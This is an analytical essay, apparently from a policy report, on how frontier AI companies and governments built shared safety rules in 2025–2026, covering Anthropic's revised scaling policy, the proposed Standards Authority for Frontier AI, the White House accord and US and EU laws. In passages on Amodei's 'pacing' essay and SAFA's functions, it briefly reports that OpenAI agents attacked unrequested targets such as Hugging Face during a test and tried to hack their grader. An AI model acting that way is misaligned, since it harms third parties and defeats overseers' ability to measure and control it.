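Anthropic had loosened parts of its policy before. In October 2024 it extended the maximum time between full assessments of its models from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, not from the few employees able to steal one.

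Anthropic made a more serious change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment to pause, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but did not lower any safeguard already in place. GovAI described its first reaction as "rather negative".

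Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the rest carried on, it argued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

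Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One critic, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

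The critics have the stronger argument. The original promise was valuable because it applied even when rivals were less careful, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic was free to revise a voluntary policy and had warned that it might, but by its own account it withdrew the promise before that situation had arisen.

The new version does require some delays for "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors can make such a case, it must delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Neither requirement applies in a close race where at least one competitor cannot make that case. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart,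 so Anthropic probably did not have to delay when it reported meeting the threshold in November.

On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve its work on alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

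These steps are better evidence of commitment than a framework because they slowed Anthropic down. They also complicate the position in its prospectus that it would limit its pace only if the whole industry did. But Anthropic chose the length of each delay, and its competitors cannot count on it to do the same again.

The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and send some of them to outside reviewers, who may criticise the company publicly. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request these reviews and must approve the reviewers. The reviews could expose a bad decision but would not necessarily stop it.

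### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members at that point.

The forum publishes guidance on testing and safeguards, including a description of what a safety framework should contain. It also helps run a research fund of more than $10 million. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Sharing this information could be useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

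The forum cannot enforce any of its guidance. Its founders set it up to exchange knowledge, they fund it, and no law requires a developer to belong. A company could leave without losing its customers or insurance. Punishing a member could also raise antitrust questions that an official regulator would not face in the same way. The forum's members are mostly incumbents, as one would expect of a governance unit, but it does not oversee compliance with any rules.

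The forum has no equivalent of INPO's inspections and grades, or of the NRC's power to close a plant. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is partly meant to fill this gap.

### From Seoul to Dumfries House

Two declarations in late 2026 had more powerful sponsors. One was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September. The heads of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed it, as did Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the accord's four recommendations: internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The signatories had already adopted several of these practices.

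The accord is voluntary, but auditors and board committees would at least give outsiders and directors a way to check whether a company follows its own rules. Amodei sees the accord as support for his proposal earlier that month that developers admit "embedded evaluators", outside examiners with access similar to an employee's. An auditor who visits occasionally would probably see much less than an embedded evaluator.

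The Dumfries House Principles are less demanding than the accord or the Seoul commitments. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then arranged confidential talks. The foundation published the ten principles on 4 December. They state that AI should serve people and the environment, that humans should remain accountable for it and that societies should share its benefits and burdens fairly. They also call for "prudence at the frontier".

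The principles are not legally binding. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents them as values for judging choices and says their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". They carry no penalties, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), though critics could later quote them back at the companies.

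The companies may not even be signatories in the usual sense. LaCasse calls them signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, but the Ditchley Foundation says only that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere took part in the work. It would also be much harder to show that a company had been insufficiently prudent than to show that it had missed a Seoul deadline.

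### A conception of control or parallel promises?

These rules are still separate promises, though the companies write them in similar terms. The frameworks pass the first two tests for a skilled actor's success, since METR and Anthropic published the idea and rivals then wrote their own policies. They do poorly on the third test, whether members keep to a rule when they would gain by breaking it. Eight signatories missed the one deadline that anyone could easily check, and the first company to adopt a framework withdrew its most demanding promise because of competition.

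The frameworks also don't address the main financial danger, because none of them limits how much a developer spends on computing power or how far it cuts its prices. If rivals matched Anthropic's delays, that would come closer to such a limit than any list of thresholds.

Managers also need a shared understanding to interpret what a rival is doing. The clauses about competitors depend on this, because a developer has to decide whether another company's release is dangerous and whether its safeguards are comparable. Anthropic admits it will often not have enough information to tell, and a developer cannot easily see which tests a rival left out.

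## Could the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI govern the field?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create an industry body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would write common safety standards for the most capable AI models. SAFA would set rules for reporting incidents and decide who is qualified to audit a developer, which could help developers judge one another's conduct. But the companies have not explained what would happen to a developer that ignored its standards, and they do not appear to have launched it by early December 2026. As planned, SAFA could probably coordinate companies that already want to cooperate, but it would have little power over the rest.

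### How the plan came about

The plan comes from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He proposed that the United States set up a standards body similar to FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers. The federal government would oversee it, and the industry would pay most of its costs. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

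The authority would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scored highly enough as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Developers would help design the early tests, but the authority would eventually write its own and keep them secret so nobody could tailor a model to them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

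Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted the government to do more. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding tests and audits. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous releases. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI wrote the same month that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" should ultimately set the rules.

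Hassabis's version seemed to have the best chance in Washington. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. That effort stalled, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything further.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on companies to coordinate their testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's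 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

Self-regulation was therefore the companies' second choice. This makes it harder to argue that they devised SAFA to keep the government out, although they may still come to prefer self-regulation.

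### The promises to slow down

While the companies were discussing standards, their leaders also began to talk about slowing development. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among them. The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

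Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both stopped. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown, which he thought had made little sense in 2023. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The targets included Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

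His plan has three steps, with different conditions:

- **Embedded evaluators:** outside examiners work inside each company and check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever other companies did.
- **Coordination among democracies:** frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei made this conditional on the rest of the industry, and said that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.
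- **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic's unconditional promise in September covered access for evaluators but not a slower pace. Amodei also wrote that pacing would mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that this had been done, not halting training or technical progress. The six-week training delay he disclosed in November went beyond the September promise.

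OpenAI's position changed within two weeks. On 11 September, The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that Altman had told staff the company was open to slowing down. After Amodei's essay, Altman backed pacing. He said its drawbacks were worth accepting to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). On 23 September he told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, and called for global standards.

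Altman promised more than Amodei did, but his promise is harder to check. Whether an evaluator has access to Anthropic's offices and systems is a yes-or-no question. A rival could not easily tell whether OpenAI had slowed down, because nobody outside the company knows how fast it would otherwise have moved. This is a good reason to want a body like SAFA, provided its auditors can see a company's plans as well as its finished products.

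### What SAFA would do

The fullest account of SAFA's planned work is by 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of The Information's reporting for a Chinese financial news site. It lists four functions. SAFA would:

- support testing by outside groups before a developer deploys a model
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- define what companies must do to carry out their existing voluntary commitments
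- set qualifications for independent auditors.

Defining the voluntary commitments may be the most useful of these, because many are too vague for an outsider to check. For example, a company's promise of an outside audit means very little until someone decides what the auditor may see. Common definitions would also make it easier for a developer to apply its clause about less careful competitors.

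Reporting rules could matter more than tests before release. According to 李, the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, so a check on finished models might have come too late. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that some risks now emerge during development. It has offered to help the industry write technical standards but does not want to impose any.

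The working group had not settled several basic questions when the plan became public:

| Question | Position in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who must join? | Undecided |
| Which models count as frontier models? | SAFA would set the benchmarks, but had not yet done so |
| Would SAFA test models itself? | Under discussion |
| Who does what, SAFA or the government's testing centre? | Undecided |
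| What happens to a company that breaks the rules? | Not explained |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre within the Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models, but members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. Some of them wanted SAFA to add to CAISI's tests. CAISI also lost its director, Chris Fall, who resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

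A private body could pay for more computing power and better salaries than a small government office. However, with two testers, a developer could cite whichever result it preferred. The companies that CAISI examines do not fund it, an advantage that SAFA would find difficult to copy.

### Who built the coalition

Others had already suggested FINRA as a model (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026), but Hassabis set the agenda by turning the suggestion into a detailed public proposal. A week later, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported that support was building. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on a version of his idea, although both had initially held that government should decide.

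Hassabis also acted as a broker, speaking to both the Trump administration and other developers, whose leaders he said broadly agreed with him. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes him as a scientist who, unusually, is respected by rival camps in AI. His proposal started with voluntary reviews, which suited an administration that disliked regulation, but these could later become mandatory, which came closer to Amodei's aim. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) presents the timing of compulsory powers as one of the main differences between Hassabis and Amodei.

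The proposed common identity was "Frontier Lab". Hassabis wrote that the label would carry significant prestige and that any organisation could earn it by building a capable enough model. This framing turned a burden into a mark of status, much as the Boston museum's new purpose had flattered its donors. Amodei instead appealed to shared risk, asking every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Nuclear executives had similarly believed that they were hostages of each other.

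The people being considered to lead or advise SAFA also seem chosen to reassure different groups. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Other possible leaders included Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, and Condoleezza Rice, a former Republican secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano. The working group had not approached everyone on the list, so the list is better evidence of the founders' strategy than of who will take part.

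This is a stronger case of social skill than the spread of safety frameworks, because the three companies are close rivals and SAFA would require more of them. But skill is only part of the explanation, since the White House had told them to reach an agreement and the Hugging Face incident had frightened people across the industry. The same leaders had made the same proposal a few weeks earlier and failed to get a public–private body.

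The government version failed partly because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. Both were outside the coalition. Meta and many developers of open models were then expected to fall outside SAFA's first round of evaluations. The stated reason was that the definition of a frontier model was unsettled, and SAFA's standards could still cover these developers later if their models became capable enough. It is also easier to write rules with three companies than with ten, especially if the ten include Meta, which had just helped to defeat the earlier plan.

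Huang and Zuckerberg were not the disorganised outsiders that Fligstein expects, and Huang had President Trump's support. At a conference in September, Huang called predictions of catastrophe irresponsible, and Trump phoned him while he was on stage. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes".

The White House accord of 29 September brought Meta and Nvidia into a separate, looser arrangement. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying of it, "They're going to be policing each other". Zuckerberg publicly supported its audits and controls, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord could help SAFA indirectly, because all the signatories accepted independent audits and SAFA hopes to decide who is qualified to carry them out. Meta could therefore end up using SAFA's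 standards without having joined it. That would be a considerable success for the founders, but it depends on Meta not choosing auditors by some other standard.

### Would it serve its founders?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but questioned "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Others in the industry similarly worried that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and give open-model developers little say in the standards.

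SAFA could favour its founders. It would choose the benchmarks that decide which competitors need testing. A month's review before release would be a nuisance for Google but could be a serious delay for a start-up with one product and little cash. SAFA could also write its standards on the assumption that developers control access to their models. Anthropic can block dangerous requests with a classifier and cut off a user who misbehaves, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do either once people have downloaded it. A rule requiring such controls would effectively ban open models above the threshold, even if nobody had intended that. In medicine, the cost of clinical trials similarly favoured companies that could already afford them.

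Hassabis anticipated some of these objections. His proposal exempts models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and gives open-source representatives seats on the board, though it is unclear whether SAFA will keep those seats. Supporters can also point out that testing costs are unlikely to keep out a company that has already spent enough on computing to train a frontier model. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to suit itself. His June proposal would have let the government block Anthropic's own releases, which would be an unlikely request if his only aim were to hold back competitors.

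The exemption might hurt the founders, much as U.S. Steel suffered from its own price list. If SAFA's members spend a month on review and a slightly weaker competitor does not, some customers will buy from the competitor. The founders would then have a reason to widen membership, which critics would probably also call exclusion.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a different complaint from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. It also counts Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive and British deputy prime minister, among the critics of letting AI companies police themselves. On this view, the main danger is that SAFA will require too little of its members, whether or not it keeps anyone out. A person who once worked with the Frontier Model Forum made the related point that companies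 and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by setting up new institutions without solving the problem.

Some supporters reply that a government regulator would be worse. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said that one would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues for approval and a handicap against China. Fortune (2026), which reported his comments, replied that many industries have thrived under safety regulation. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the White House accord as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

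Gadinis's argument works only if the standard-setter is independent, but SAFA's founders would choose its leaders and probably fund it. Some of the possible advisers also have conflicts of interest. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Barnes runs METR, which Amodei named as a possible embedded evaluator, so she could be advising on qualifications her own organisation would need. Few people understand frontier models well enough to advise, and most of them have some connection to the companies, so some conflicts are probably unavoidable. Publishing them and keeping advisers out of decisions about their own organisations would help.

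Of the two dangers, weak standards seem more likely at first. SAFA could not keep anyone out of the market, so a rival could ignore it, but nothing would stop the founders from writing rules that they already meet. The danger of exclusion would grow if governments or large customers began to require SAFA's approval. Hassabis's final stage, in which a model must pass before release, raises the same difficulty, because a body needs that power to stop a dangerous model but could also use it against a competitor.

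### How its powers compare with FINRA's

FINRA addresses this difficulty by answering to a government supervisor, the SEC. SAFA's founders have copied FINRA's structure without such a supervisor, and most of FINRA's other powers are either missing from SAFA or undecided.

| Power | FINRA | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Yes, but the SEC must approve most of them | Yes, with no outside approval |
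| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Undecided |
| Monitoring | Examines firms' records and watches trading every day | Incident reports and support for outside tests |
| Licensing | Licenses the people who sell securities | Qualifies auditors, not developers |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion and bans on individuals | None announced |
| Disputes | Resolves them between investors and firms | None announced |
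| Funding | Members' fees | Probably the industry |
| Supervision | The SEC inspects it and hears appeals | None |

SAFA's licensing power would let it refuse to recognise an incompetent auditor, but not stop an incompetent developer from training a model. Its standards for auditors would still be useful, since a good auditor can find problems that a company has missed or hidden. But somebody would need the authority to act on those findings, and the experience of Responsible Care suggests that audits change little without that authority.

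Monitoring is also harder in AI than in securities trading. FINRA can compare millions of trades, and a suspicious pattern looks much the same at any firm. Each AI developer trains its models in its own way, and many of the important events happen on its internal systems long before release. Embedded evaluators would come closer to FINRA's daily surveillance than pre-release tests would. Amodei wanted governments to require every frontier developer to have embedded evaluators, but SAFA's reported functions do not include them.

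SAFA's small membership also makes punishment difficult. FINRA has thousands of members and can expel one without endangering itself. If SAFA expelled one of its three founders, it would lose a large part of its budget and much of its authority over the industry. A founder could also threaten to leave to get a rule softened. Three companies of roughly similar strength can reach an agreement fairly easily, but none is strong enough to make the other two keep it.

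Hassabis's original proposal included coordinating slowdowns in AI development, whereas FINRA does not coordinate how fast brokers expand. SAFA's reported functions do not include this power. Agreeing to limit development also exposes rivals to more antitrust risk than agreeing on tests, and a body without government backing is poorly placed to take that risk.

SAFA could still gain influence before any law required membership. Insurers or large business customers could ask every developer for an audit that meets SAFA's standards. A company that failed would then lose sales, even though SAFA itself could not fine it. Members' discounts gave FINRA's predecessor influence in a similar way.

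## What have governments done to support or block shared rules?

Governments have mostly endorsed safety practices that developers had already adopted. California, New York and the European Union have turned several of these practices into legal duties. The White House has brought rival companies together and set dates for their promises, but it let a plan for an officially supervised body stall. Members of Congress have proposed letting officials block dangerous models, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

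### The order that stalled

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order would have given the industry's standards body the link to government that SAFA lacks.

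Accounts differ on why the order stalled. 李 attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, while Stan reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both may be right, since officials who disliked the idea could cite the opposition of two of the industry's most powerful executives.

The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree among themselves first, whereas American brokers had authority from Congress before they set up their self-regulator. The AI companies have to write their rules without knowing whether the government will ever back them, and without Meta, which had no reason to join once the order stalled.

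Even a signed order might have achieved less than its supporters hoped. A president can tell federal agencies to test models and can influence which companies the government buys from. But the brokers' self-regulator got its legal powers from Congress, and an executive order probably could not have made Meta join a private body or pay its fines.

### Lunch at the White House

Zuckerberg soon produced an alternative. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the White House accord of 29 September to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. He was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch. Huang helped gather support among the guests.

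Zuckerberg had settled the terms of the discussion before most of the guests sat down, which is agenda setting much as Fligstein describes it. The two executives who had opposed a supervised body therefore shaped the agreement that the government endorsed instead.

The accord had no penalties and, at first, no deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

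The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and supervised FINRA when he ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

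Under the last, looser commitment, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the companies have no deadline for finishing an audit, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" their controls are supposed to cover. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor and giving it very little to examine.

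The dates still make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because anyone can ask in January whether Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have hired auditors. By early December the accord had changed what these companies promised, but it was too soon to say whether it had affected their behaviour.

The timetable may also weaken SAFA. All six signatories are due to choose their auditors by the end of the year, probably before SAFA has set any qualifications for auditors. Faisal reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which gives that older industry body an official role that SAFA does not yet have.

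### Testing by consent

The American government also tests models, but only when developers let it. CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It measures what models can do, particularly in areas that affect national security, and helps develop standards. It cannot require a company to give it access to a model or punish a company that refuses.

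OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to major models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed agreements too, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. This is a change for developers, who are usually reluctant to show outsiders an unreleased product.

In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

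Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A developer that sells to the government, or hopes for its help in getting electricity and chips, already has good reasons not to release a model that officials object to. But this informal veto works poorly as a shared rule because, without published criteria, a company cannot tell whether officials are treating its rivals the same way.

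### Company practices that became law

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American state law on the safety of frontier models. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois has since enacted SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

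The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Independent experts consulted companies and others, then wrote a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these requirements.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code |
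|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Write it, follow it and give it to the regulator |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

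All three regimes adopted the frontier safety framework, which began as a voluntary policy at Anthropic. Most importantly, a large developer in California must now follow its own framework. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, which was already common practice among companies.

In an early dispute over SB 53, The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A year earlier, this would have been an argument about a broken promise rather than a broken law. Even under SB 53, though, the argument depended on a vague sentence that OpenAI had written.

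The developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes and explains the change. SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this. Because the law enforces whatever a company promises, it may even encourage companies to promise less.

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. At the same rate, a European fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Neither California nor New York requires approval before a release. New York's legislature first voted for fines of up to $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down and brought the text closer to California's.

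OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the European code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

Mistral's signature is probably the code's clearest addition to the Seoul commitments. The company had missed the Seoul deadline, but the code requires it to have a safety framework for any model in the Act's highest-risk group. The Chinese developers that missed the same deadline did not sign the code in 2025, and Zhipu and MiniMax were probably too small to face California's heaviest duties. These laws have therefore done more to hold companies to their existing frameworks than to reach companies without one.

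### Bills that would impose new rules

Every serious proposal in Congress goes beyond transparency. Hashim and colleagues compare three that were current on 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers.

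| | Who tests | Who can block a release | Do stronger state laws survive? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The federal government | Yes | Not law, no formal Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The federal government, whose approval every advanced model would need | Yes | Not law, no Republican backer |
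| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside each company | The Commerce Secretary | Yes | Discussion draft, one Republican backer |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | No, for laws on frontier AI | Never introduced, under revision |

The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding proposal. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, which matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs also promised civil penalties and said that "no industry gets to police itself".

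Two parts of the bill cover problems that voluntary frameworks do not address. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so companies would bear more of the harm that now falls on outsiders. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or how much the developer puts into building new models. Limiting computing power in this way might relieve some of the pressure on developers, both financial and to cut corners. Developers have not attempted such limits in any private agreement.

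The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most measures would begin in the middle of 2028.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both FRONTIER and MONITOR depend on independent testers. This could suit SAFA, which plans to set qualifications for auditors, but a federal regulator might prefer to choose the testers itself.

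### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

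The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it on sale.

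The rules for evaluators are just as weak. Evaluators would have to warn the department of an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, but they would register themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. That seems likely, because developers could switch auditors and the department could not set standards for audits.

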